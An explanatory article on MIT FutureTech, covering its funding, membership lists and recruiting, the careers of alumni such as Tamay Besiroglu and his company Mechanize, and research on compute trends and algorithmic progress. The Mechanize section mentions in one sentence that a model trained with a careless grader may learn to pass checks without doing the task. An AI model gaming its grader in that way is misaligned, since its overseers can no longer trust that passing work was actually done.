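# The researchers and alumni of MIT FutureTech and their careers

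## What MIT FutureTech is and who counts as a member or alumnus

MIT FutureTech is a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studies what drives progress in computing and artificial intelligence, and how that progress affects the economy. Neil Thompson founded it in 2019 and directs it. Its computer scientists, engineers and economists study questions such as how fast algorithms improve and which jobs would be cost-effective to automate. The group also houses the AI Risk Initiative, which catalogues the risks of AI and the responses to them. Its alumni include Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks and forecasts AI development.

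The group belongs to both MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and the Initiative on the Digital Economy, a research centre inside MIT's business school, the Sloan School of Management. Its contracts are also split between CSAIL and Sloan. Peter Slattery's *Positions at MITFutureTech* (2023) offered economists a main appointment at Sloan and a second one at CSAIL. *Opportunities at FutureTech*, MIT FutureTech's list of openings in November 2026, includes a robotics post with the main appointment at CSAIL and the second at Sloan.

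According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Neil Thompson* profile, the group has attracted over $25 million since 2019 and grown to over 110 researchers, which would make it one of the largest at MIT. Both figures are the group's own and come without a breakdown.

MIT CSAIL's undated news item *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project* announced that Thompson would use a $13 million grant to launch FutureTech, with the official launch at a workshop on September 30 and October 1. Good Ventures dates the grant to March 2022 in *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)*, so the workshop was presumably that autumn. But Good Ventures also says the grant was for hiring new staff and expanding Thompson's lab, which means the lab already existed. This is consistent with the 2019 founding date if Thompson started the lab that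 year, then launched it publicly and got the money to hire at scale in 2022.

Most of the money seems to come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures gives on the advice of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which first recommended $550,688 for Thompson's research in November 2020. The 2022 grant was $13,277,348 over four years. Good Ventures recorded another $2,911,324 in a 2023 entry under the same title, and Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3.6 million in a 2025 entry. The four grants total about $20.3 million, or about four fifths of $25 million. Open Philanthropy filed all four under potential risks from advanced AI. A group that mostly studies the economics of computing has therefore been funded largely by money meant for AI safety, which helps to explain whom it recruits and where it advertises. Its other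 funders include the National Science Foundation, Microsoft, Accenture and IBM.

Thompson trained in the same fields the group works in. He has bachelor's degrees in physics, economics and international development from Queen's University, a master's in economics from the London School of Economics, and master's degrees in computer science and statistics and a doctorate in business and public policy from Berkeley. Before academia he worked for Bain and Company, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the United Nations and the Canadian Parliament, among others. He then became an assistant professor of innovation and strategy at Sloan, where he co-directed the Experimental Innovation Lab, and was a visiting professor at Harvard. He is now a principal research scientist at CSAIL and the Initiative on the Digital Economy. According to MIT CSAIL, FutureTech was inspired by his work on Moore's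 law, Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year or two. Manufacturers are now running into physical and economic limits on shrinking transistors, and Thompson wanted to know what happens to progress after that.

### The team page

MIT FutureTech's *Team* page is the closest thing to a membership list. In April 2026 it listed 90 current names and 58 more under "Alumni".

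| Kind of attachment | Names | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientists | 7 | Research staff, Slattery among them |
| Postdocs | 5 | Researchers with a doctorate, on fixed terms |
| Research assistants | 11 | Mostly junior researchers, Hans Gundlach among them |
| Doctoral students | 8 | PhD students working with the group |
| Affiliate professors | 10 | Academics with a main post elsewhere |
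| Visitors | 2 | One scientist and one research student |
| Undergraduates | 20 | Student researchers, not all from MIT |
| Other current names | 27 | Thompson, the heads of AI and algorithms, professors, other researchers and affiliates, fellows, a master's student, operations staff and software developers |
| Alumni | 58 | Former members of any kind |

These titles are a poor guide to how much someone works with the group. Alexander Saeri is listed only as "Researcher", although he directs the AI Risk Initiative and also works at the University of Queensland in Australia. An affiliate professor may have written one paper with Thompson or many.

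Ninety is also fewer than 110, and at least eight of the 90 are administrators or developers. Growth later in 2026 and omissions could each account for some of the difference. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Team* list of March 2026 included six students from MIT's Undergraduate Research Opportunities Program (UROP), through which undergraduates join research groups for a term or more. Only two, Elisa Zhang and Suhani Gharia, were on FutureTech's own page a month later. Someone missing from that page may therefore still have worked in the group.

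The team page does not list when people joined or left, or what positions they held afterwards. It therefore shows that Besiroglu was once a member, but not when he left or where he went.

### Who is an alumnus

In the group's usage, an alumnus need not have graduated, and the individual profiles seldom show whether someone has. MIT FutureTech's *Irene Tang* profile describes a second-year MIT student of AI and economics, yet Tang is on the alumni list. Amelia Michael is also on the list, and MIT FutureTech's *Amelia Michael* profile still describes a third-year student at Brown University. The group seems to post a profile when someone arrives and not update it. The label covers both students who stayed briefly and the co-founder of a research institute, so the number of alumni is a weak measure of how many careers the group has shaped.

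Maja Svanberg is harder to classify. The group lists her as an alumnus, but MIT FutureTech's *Maja Svanberg* profile still describes her as an affiliate researcher and a current MIT student. She is certainly no longer an MIT student. She received her master's degree from the MIT Technology and Policy Program in 2023, and when the program interviewed her, she had already moved home to Stockholm and planned to spend the summer finishing the project behind her thesis. That project led to *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a January 2024 working paper on where computer vision is cheaper than human labour. MIT CSAIL's press office still called her an affiliate researcher of the group that year in *Rethinking AI's impact*.

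The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy posted a paper co-authored by Svanberg under the date of May 22, 2026, three years after she left Massachusetts. This is most likely the 2024 paper posted again, perhaps in a revised form, since it has the same five authors and its one-sentence summary repeats the last sentence of the 2024 abstract almost word for word. The entry is therefore not evidence that she has come back, and "alumnus" remains the better description.

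The MIT AI Risk Initiative keeps its own alumni list. Its *About Us* page of November 2026 lists 30 people under "Former team members, collaborators, and students", up from 16 in March. Several are outsiders who helped with the project. Stephen Casper is listed as a collaborator from CSAIL and Risto Uuk as one from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Graham Ryan is a partner in a law firm. FutureTech's team page doesn't list any of the three as current members or alumni, so it would be a mistake to call Casper a FutureTech alumnus because he is on the Initiative's list.

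Only one person, the researcher Emily Grundy, is on both alumni lists. According to the Initiative, Audrey Lorvo and Clelia Lacarriere each worked as a research assistant at FutureTech, but the group does not count them among its alumni. Six of the Initiative's 30 alumni, among them Gharia and the research fellow Spencer Michaels, were current members of FutureTech in April. They may have left the group by November, or they may have left only the Initiative, but without dates it is impossible to tell. Kun Zhao, a behavioural scientist, went from independent collaborator in March to senior researcher at FutureTech in November.

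FutureTech's own list is the safer basis for tracing careers because it does not count outside helpers of the Initiative as former members. It will still omit people who did real work there.

### How people join

MIT FutureTech does much of its recruiting on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and counts AI risk among its main concerns. In an undated notice there, it advertised for a postdoc in "AI Performance & Safety" to help found a new Fundamental AI Group. The postdoc would work with Jonathan Rosenfeld, FutureTech's head of AI and an early researcher on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance varies with its size, data and training computation.

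The duties were mostly experimental. The postdoc would test how performance, robustness and safety change as models grow, build test environments for AI agents, and develop tools for judging alignment techniques, which are meant to make a system behave as its developers intend. Throughout the programme, the group wanted to know whether a system's safety can be predicted before it is trained. Applicants needed a doctorate in computer science or a related field, experience training small and large models, and a record of empirical research in an area such as scaling, safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). The group offered $65,000 to $75,000 a year and evidently knew this was low for someone with those skills, since it added in brackets that MIT's personnel department had set the salaries, "unfortunately".

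By November 2026 a very similar post was titled "AI Performance and Predictability". The title no longer mentioned safety, but the work still involved it. It kept the question about prediction before training and added one about whether dangerous behaviour can emerge in a swarm of agents that are each safe on their own.

FutureTech also recruits economists. In December 2023 Slattery advertised four postdocs at $70,000, open to people with a doctorate in economics or a related field and expertise in computing or AI. The projects included studying what AI models will be able to automate as they grow, which bottlenecks might limit the gains, and how automating one task affects the rest of a business process. Even for these jobs, he began with the relevance of the group's work to AI risk, and said FutureTech was among Open Philanthropy's ten largest grantees in global catastrophic risk and AI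 governance. That will draw people who already care about AI safety, so when an alumnus later takes a job in the field, their earlier convictions may have influenced the choice more than the group did.

FutureTech was looking for three more economics postdocs for 2026, on terms of one to three years. It would offer a one-year term only to someone who had already secured their next job as an assistant professor, research scientist or research economist.

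The entry requirements for junior staff are lower. In 2024, MIT FutureTech required a technical associate to have a bachelor's degree and two years of relevant research experience, which could include undergraduate work. Its 2026 *Research Assistant* notice, for a project on AI in science, set a minimum of a bachelor's degree in computer science, data science or a related field, with statistical training and a working knowledge of a language such as Python. For the AI Risk Initiative, the *Senior Researcher* notice lists at least five years of applied research, publications in a social science, and experience of surveys and systematic reviews, in which researchers search and code a whole literature by a fixed procedure. A doctorate is welcome but not necessary. Candidates do a short test task and an interview, and perhaps a paid trial. The initiative slightly prefers people who can work hours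 that overlap with Australia, where part of the team is.

All three of these jobs last one year and can be renewed. Even MIT FutureTech's opening for a head of operations was for a one-year term that depended on grant money. Such short contracts make a long alumni list likely, whether or not people like working there.

Visa rules also make it much harder for foreigners with only a first degree to join. An economics student wrote below the 2024 notice that they would love to apply but that the group did not sponsor visas for such posts. According to the reply, this was because of MIT and US immigration rules, and the group sometimes hires people remotely. For the senior researcher post, the group can arrange a J-1, a US exchange visa, but only for applicants with a doctorate.

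Undergraduates can join without going through the job market. The MIT AI Risk Initiative labels many of its students "MIT UROP", including some, such as Gharia and Aileen Liang, who study at nearby Wellesley College. The team page of the wider group, MIT FutureTech, lists 20 undergraduates, including Laura Messner, a student at Columbia in New York.

Others come through outside fellowships, mostly to the AI Risk Initiative. Seven people on its November page were linked to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a Massachusetts nonprofit that runs AI safety fellowships. Most were research or summer fellows, but one was a research assistant and another was a volunteer. Three more people came through the Mentorship for Alignment Research Students programme, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. Of these ten, only Michaels and Catherine Simons were on FutureTech's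 own team page in April, both as research fellows.

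## Tamay Besiroglu and the other alumni

Before he came to MIT, Tamay Besiroglu worked at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. He co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, left it in 2025 to start Mechanize, and moved to the AI laboratory Google DeepMind in August 2026. The affiliations on his papers show that his time at FutureTech overlapped with his time at Epoch AI.

Besiroglu kept a tie to MIT FutureTech for more than a year after Epoch AI began, as the affiliations on his papers show. In February 2022, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gave his affiliation only as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That December, when Epoch AI was already running, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) listed him only at MIT FutureTech. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu,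 Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) in January 2024 and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) in March listed him at both MIT FutureTech and Epoch AI.

The nature of the tie is less clear. An affiliation on a paper doesn't prove a paid post, and researchers often keep listing the affiliation they had when the work started. The compute divide team thanked the participants of a workshop that FutureTech hosted in July 2022, eighteen months before the paper came out. By March 2024 Besiroglu's contact address was at Epoch AI, which was presumably his main employer by then. The two organisations remained connected after that, and Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* page listed Neil Thompson as a research adviser in March 2026.

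### Four papers on compute, algorithms and growth

The first of the four papers is closer to an Epoch AI paper than to a FutureTech one. Besiroglu was its only author from MIT, and two of his five co-authors, Jaime Sevilla and Anson Ho, were at Epoch AI by 2024. The team collected 123 milestone machine learning systems going back to 1952 and estimated each system's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute over time, whose slopes give doubling times.

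Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. It then doubled about every six months as deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) became the dominant approach. Sevilla and colleagues also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo in late 2015. These used 10 to 100 times more compute than other models of the time, and their compute doubled about every ten months.

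The claim about very large models is the least certain. It is based on only 16 systems, and the doubling time could plausibly range from 8 to 17 months. The team acknowledged that they chose the systems in this group by intuition, then found a statistical threshold to justify the choice. The six-month figure is better supported, and it corrected a well-known estimate from 2018, when Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI calculated a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems. At that rate, compute would grow more than elevenfold in a year, compared with fourfold if it doubled every six months.

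*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* came wholly from FutureTech. Nicholas Emery-Xu, a doctoral student in economics at UCLA, also belonged to the group. The three authors wanted to know what would happen to economic growth if scientists everywhere took up deep learning, and their answer depends on how much research relies on capital, which here mostly means computers. In their model, the output of new ideas depends on research capital, on the number of researchers and on the stock of existing ideas. Three exponents, β for capital, γ for researchers and θ for existing ideas, set how strongly output responds to each. In the long run the stock of ideas grows at the rate

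n(β + γ) / (1 − β − θ)

where n is the growth rate of the population. The exponent for capital, β, is in both the top and the bottom of the fraction because capital feeds on its own results. New ideas make the economy richer, a richer economy invests more in research equipment, and the equipment helps to produce more ideas. The supply of researchers can only grow as fast as the population. With γ at 2/5 and θ at 1/2, values that Besiroglu and colleagues used for illustration, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 doubles the long-run growth rate.

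They then tested whether deep learning has a higher β than other research. They took 151 models for two computer vision tasks, published between 2012 and 2021, and estimated how much performance depended on computing power and how much on the researchers' skill. Skill is hard to observe, so they trained a neural network to infer it from publication records. They estimated that a competitive firm doing research with deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering. American universities spent only about 6% of their research budgets in those fields on equipment and software in 2020, so that share had plenty of room to grow.

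In the growth model, these estimates imply productivity growth of 1.7 to 2 times the American average of the past 70 years. The journal *Research Policy* published the paper in 2024, and *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) cites it. The weak step is generalizing from computer vision to all other research. The estimate assumes that deep learning spreads through the whole research sector, but field biologists mostly can't get better results by using more chips, as image recognition researchers often can.

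If research comes to depend on computing, it matters who can afford the computers. Besiroglu studied this in the compute divide paper with five others, three of whom (Thompson, Amelia Michael and Xueyun Luo) were also at FutureTech. They looked at the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and only about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams of only industry researchers made about 81%. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) released that year, industry laboratories alone made 16 and academic ones alone made one.

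The team also compared the hardware described in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for machine learning. Industry groups reported machines about five times as powerful as those of other groups. Across 25 subfields, a 10% rise in words such as "GPU" or "large-scale" in abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. Word counts are a rough measure of computing, and the correlation doesn't show that the cost of computing drove the academics out.

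Besiroglu and colleagues worried mainly that if academics can't train large models, fewer people without a commercial stake will be able to study how these models work or where they fail. They therefore recommended publicly funded computing for academics, with priority for research on interpretability, safety and security. They also recommended giving outside researchers and auditors controlled access to companies' models. Of the four papers, this one is the closest to AI safety policy.

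### How the eight-month estimate works

Besiroglu, Thompson and Carl Guo represented FutureTech on *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which they wrote with six authors at Epoch AI. The group found that better methods had halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Ho and colleagues measured this mostly from published test scores, rather than by retraining old models and comparing them with new ones. They gathered over 400 language models tested on one of three standard collections of text. For 231 of these, they had the test score, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data that the method needs. To stop a few papers from dominating the main analysis, they used at most three models from each paper.

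They began with a known scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data (α and β are unrelated to the exponents in the growth model). The formula has no term for progress over time, so the team replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the year of publication. If a model from 2020 has the same size and data as one from 2015 but makes fewer errors, it counts as a larger model trained on more text. The size of that adjustment measures algorithmic progress.

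Fitting the equation gives one doubling time for effective parameters and another for effective data. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × data, so the two growth rates add. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months, which means the real compute needed for a given result would halve every 8 months.

The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, and their overall 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months. Over two years, a halving time of eight months would cut the required compute to an eighth, five months would cut it to a twenty-eighth, and 14 months to just under a third. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more than better algorithms to the improvement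 of language models.

Their estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out gains from fine-tuning or from prompting a model to reason step by step. It also assumes smooth progress at the same rate for models of every size, though *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) has since found that the gains depend heavily on scale.

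### Mechanize and its critics

In April 2025 Besiroglu announced Mechanize, which he founded with two other Epoch AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that the company's stated aim was to "enable the full automation of the economy". On its website, the company measured the market by the total wages of everyone now working, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Besiroglu said the immediate focus was white-collar work, since manual labour would need robots.

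Mechanize's actual product is much narrower. It makes reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks for training AI models. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, describes each coding environment as a prompt, a working codebase and a grader. The model might have to add a feature, deploy an app or fix a bug, according to the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle. The grader scores the result, and training uses that score as a reward signal to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mechanize started with software because code can be graded. A model trained with a carelessly written grader may learn to pass the check without doing the task.

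The launch drew two kinds of criticism. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of powerful AI, told Besiroglu that his company was the opposite of keeping the world safe and called him "a traitor." Her charge assumes that he had been on her side, which his published work only partly supports. He had argued for more scrutiny of large models and more academic research on safety, but he had also written about faster growth through AI as a prospect worth measuring, without calling for it to be slowed down.

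A user on X raised a different worry, that the launch was "approximate confirmation" that Epoch AI's research had been feeding directly into the development of more capable systems. Dyos reported that Epoch AI did not immediately comment. The launch shows that people who had learned to measure AI progress at a nonprofit could use that expertise to speed it up, but not that AI companies had used Epoch AI's findings to build better models. Companies were free to read the papers, however, and the 2022 paper on training compute listed industry, policymakers and society among those for whom predicting progress mattered.

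Besiroglu defended automation on economic grounds. Mechanize predicted explosive growth, higher living standards and goods not yet imagined. He told TechCrunch that wages would rise because people would become more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot fill. He added that even if wages fell, people would also have income from rents, dividends and government welfare.

His argument about wages works for a partly automated economy, but it is hard to reconcile with a company that wants to automate everything, since full automation would leave no complementary roles. He would then have to rely on his second argument, and the outcome would depend on who owns the capital and what governments choose to pay. Someone with no property or shares would live on welfare.

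### The Google DeepMind arrangement

Mechanize still attracted investors. In 2026 it announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. Its backers included Nat Friedman, the former head of the code-hosting company GitHub, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By August it had about 35 people, and Business Insider reported that Google was in talks on a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Under the deal, Google would hire some of the staff to evaluate and develop its models, and take a non-exclusive licence to Mechanize's technology. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave a similar account of the talks.

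Google completed the deal in September, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that cited Business Insider. Besiroglu started at Google DeepMind in August, according to his LinkedIn profile, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved with him. Those who joined Google mainly work on mid-training, a stage between a model's first broad training and its final tuning. Mechanize remains a separate company under a new chief executive, Assadi, and expects to continue its other business. If the final licence is non-exclusive, as planned in August, Mechanize can keep supplying Google's rivals.

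The price is uncertain. IT之家 wrote that the financial terms were now public, but the only figure it gave was the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks. It also said a company might prefer such an arrangement to a takeover because the buyer gets the people and the technology without the antitrust review that a formal merger can bring. Google had earlier recruited much of the coding company Windsurf's team in a similar way.

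The move completed Besiroglu's shift from studying large AI developers to working for one. His compute divide paper had noted that companies can attract academics with salaries, computing resources and private data.

### Other alumni

Maja Svanberg's main work at FutureTech bears directly on how Mechanize describes its market. A total of all wages includes every job a machine might one day do, however much the machine would cost to build. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg and colleagues asked which tasks would be worth automating with computer vision, given the cost of developing and running the system. They found that, at the costs of the time, automation would be worthwhile for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks in the United States.

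Their example is a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking by eye whether the ingredients are good takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a camera system that took over the whole task would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. The same system could pay off for a large chain, or for a company that sold it to many bakeries. The 23% figure therefore applies to one technology at 2024 prices, and it would rise as systems got cheaper.

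Daniel Rock has studied the same problem as an academic outside AI safety. By 2023 he was at the University of Pennsylvania, where he is a professor at the Wharton School. That year he and three co-authors from OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenResearch published *GPTs are GPTs*, which estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. They counted a task as affected if a model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Svanberg and colleagues tried to answer the further question of whether a firm would find it worth paying to use AI for a task.

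Several others on the alumni list wrote papers with the group. Carl Guo worked on the estimate of algorithmic progress, and Amelia Michael on the compute divide. Yash Sherry and Thompson wrote a 2021 study of how quickly over 100 families of algorithms had improved. MIT FutureTech lists no later job for Guo, Michael or Sherry, or for Yik Siu Chan, another former member. Two of Besiroglu's other co-authors, Emery-Xu and Luo, were still listed as doctoral students on its team page in April 2026.

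## Jayson Lynch, Hans Gundlach and the study of algorithmic progress

Jayson Lynch and Hans Gundlach still work at MIT FutureTech, which lists Lynch as Head of Algorithms and Gundlach as a research assistant. In 2025 they co-wrote three papers on how fast AI methods improve and who benefits. Gundlach was first author of all three.

Lynch trained in theoretical computer science, and Erik Demaine supervised Lynch's MIT doctoral thesis, *A framework for proving the computational intractability of motion planning problems* (2020). The thesis gives a general way to show that finding a route through an environment that reacts to the traveller can be too hard for any efficient algorithm. MIT's profiles don't give the date Lynch joined FutureTech, but it was probably in 2022 or 2023. The June 2022 version of *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems* (2021) lists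 Lynch at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) cites a 2023 working paper by Lynch, Thompson and three others, though coauthors don't always share an employer.

Jayson Lynch is a research scientist and one of the group's five leads, according to MIT CSAIL's *Jayson Lynch* profile. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Jayson Lynch* profile lists *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025), which Lynch wrote with Thompson and three other co-authors. The paper extends Sherry and Thompson's study of algorithms' speed to their use of memory, and covers 118 problems and more than 800 algorithms. Many of the original papers did not include their algorithms' memory requirements, so the team had to work them out.

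Gundlach worked in AI safety before joining FutureTech in April 2024. His CV lists degrees in physics and mathematics from Berkeley and a master's in applied mathematics from Cambridge, which he finished in 2022. That winter he was a resident at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, where he looked for the parts of a Go-playing neural network responsible for one type of move. From September 2023 to January 2024 he was an AI safety fellow at Cavendish Labs in Vermont, where he worked on interpretability and helped build REBUS, a test for models that handle both images and text.

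Gundlach's post covers technical and economic questions about deep learning and quantum computing. He and Lynch have written several papers on where quantum computers might be worth using. One MIT page lists Gundlach as an author of the AI Risk Initiative's Delphi study.

### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* starts from the estimate Besiroglu helped produce, which amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency over the whole period. That estimate didn't show which inventions were responsible, and Gundlach led the attempt to find out. He designed and ran the experiments and did most of the writing, while Lynch and three senior colleagues advised, edited and helped with the figures.

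The team measured each invention by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs one unit of compute to match what an old method does with five, the gain is 5×. Earlier studies mostly treated this gain as fixed for each invention, but Gundlach and his co-authors let it vary with the amount of compute.

They began with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and varied one component at a time, such as the optimizer, which adjusts the model's parameters during training, or the method for representing word order. For each version they measured how much compute it took to reach a fixed level of error. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules (rules for how the size of the adjustments changes during training) made almost no difference.

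The gains also overlapped. All the tested changes together, including the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), gave a gain of 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× expected from multiplying the separate gains. The team then multiplied this by estimates from other research for three changes it had not tested: about 2× for networks that use only some of their parameters on each piece of text, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into units. The total was about 76×, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

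The experiments so far had used very little compute, so the next step was to see whether the gains grew with scale. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. They subtracted the error that no model can remove, which they put at 1.9, and fitted a curve to the rest:

removable error = A / Cᵅ

Here C is training compute and A is a constant. The exponent α, which sets how fast error falls as compute grows, was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. A transformer with several components reverted to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed how well transformers scale.

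The difference between 0.067 and 0.093 looks small, but a short calculation shows how much it matters. To halve the removable error, compute must grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/α. That is about 31,000 for an LSTM and 1,700 for a transformer, so each halving multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 18. The team measured an advantage of 7.9× at a removable error of 3.4, and the rest follows from the exponents:

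| Removable error | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| 3.4 | 8× |
| 1.7 | about 140× |
| 0.85 | about 2,600× |

Switching to a transformer would save someone training a tiny model seven eighths of the compute, and would save a company aiming for a quarter of that error over 99.9%. The last two rows go beyond the models the team trained. But at a removable error of 2.5, which was within the experiments, the team measured 29×, and the same arithmetic gives almost exactly that.

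The team identified one other change whose value depends on scale, a new way of dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. Two years later the "Chinchilla" study found that model size and data should grow equally. Following the older advice wastes little compute at some scales, but the waste increases as compute budgets grow.

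The team estimated that at 2023 compute budgets, about 10²² operations, switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352× gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7× and everything else 2.6×. The combined gain is about 3,360×. The first two changes, whose effects depend on the amount of compute, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. With a millionth of the compute, the gain from algorithmic progress over the same period could have been only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give in ten years.

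Alex Fogelson, another research assistant, argued that measured algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a series of models all used the same methods, but each was trained with more compute than the last. Their algorithms would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers, over which their advantage would stay at 2×. A forecaster who projects the historical rate forward could therefore be mistaking growth in compute budgets for improvement in algorithms.

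If the team is right, anything that limits compute, such as regulation or a shortage of power or chips, would also slow algorithmic progress. Large developers would also have gained far more than small ones from the past decade's inventions. And researchers could easily miss the next important invention, because it might look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test.

### Limits and replies

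The weakest part is the extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, and the team extended the resulting curves across several orders of magnitude. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes the original 22,000×, so the experiments can't show how much progress is still unexplained. The claim that most of the gain depends on scale is better supported, because the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of it in every variation.

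Little has also been published on how to scale LSTMs. Researchers have tuned transformers for years, and similar effort might have given LSTMs a better scaling exponent and narrowed the gap. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and models trained to reason at length, which have since become major sources of improvement.

The team didn't test training data either. In the revised version, they cite a September 2026 piece by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data", and acknowledge that newer datasets could matter more than their estimate allows. They assumed 3× for data, based on their own reading of other people's comparisons, and left this out of the 3,360×.

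In another reply, Whitfill argued in 2025 that the starting figure of 22,000× is inflated because the models with the best algorithms also tended to use the most compute. Correcting for this might reduce it to about 2,200×, which is less than the team's own total and would leave nothing to explain.

Economists have started to use the idea of scale-dependent progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively established that progress has favoured large scales, which is a stronger claim than such small experiments can support. It infers that if AI systems took over AI research, they might invent much better algorithms very quickly, but the full benefit would come only after someone had built enough computing capacity to use them.

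### Falling prices and the case for small models

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of using AI models after training. They combined price and performance data from Epoch AI and the testing company Artificial Analysis to measure how much it cost to reach a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. For models near the frontier, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

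Better algorithms are only one reason for this. Chips also get cheaper, and competition makes companies cut their margins. To reduce the effect of competition, the team looked only at open models, which any company can download and host, so no single seller controls the price. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 1.3× a year, and attributed the remaining fall of roughly 3× a year to algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half to two thirds of the total fall.

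The 3× estimate is quite uncertain. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate was 3.22× a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54× to 6.75×, and the rate varied strongly with the score chosen. Forecasters still use it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates of efficiency progress and gives the 3× estimate half the weight, on the grounds that the cost of running models is the ideal measure.

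Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running frontier models was rising by 3× to 18× a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning for each answer. A rising benchmark score can therefore partly reflect higher spending, and the team recommended that evaluators publish the cost of each result.

These two trends bear on an earlier argument by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), presented at a workshop on AI governance, predicts that models built or run on modest budgets will come to perform almost as well as the best. It argues that diminishing returns to scale will cancel much of the advantage held by the few large companies that can afford to train the leading systems. The usual expectation is that those companies' models will stay well ahead.

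Suppose a rich laboratory always has 1,000 times as much compute as a poor one. On the transformer curve above, with its exponent of 0.093, the rich laboratory's removable error is always about 53% of the poor one's. If the poor laboratory's error is 1, the gap between them is 0.47. Once both have increased their compute a thousandfold, the poor laboratory's error is about 0.53 and the rich one's is about 0.28, so the gap has shrunk to 0.25.

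This is compatible with the finding that large developers gain most from new algorithms, because when returns diminish, an enormous saving in compute can correspond to a small difference in error. It is harder to tell whether a small difference in error also means a small difference in usefulness. Predicting text slightly better might matter little for a chatbot but a great deal for an agent that has to get a hundred steps right in a row.

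Later evidence is mixed. The price of a given level of ability falls quickly, which supports the prediction for anyone who needs only that level, but the cost of frontier models is rising, which counts against it for anyone who needs the best available. Neither trend directly measures the gap between what rich and poor developers can build, so the prediction remains open.

### Cheating on tests, and learning by self-play

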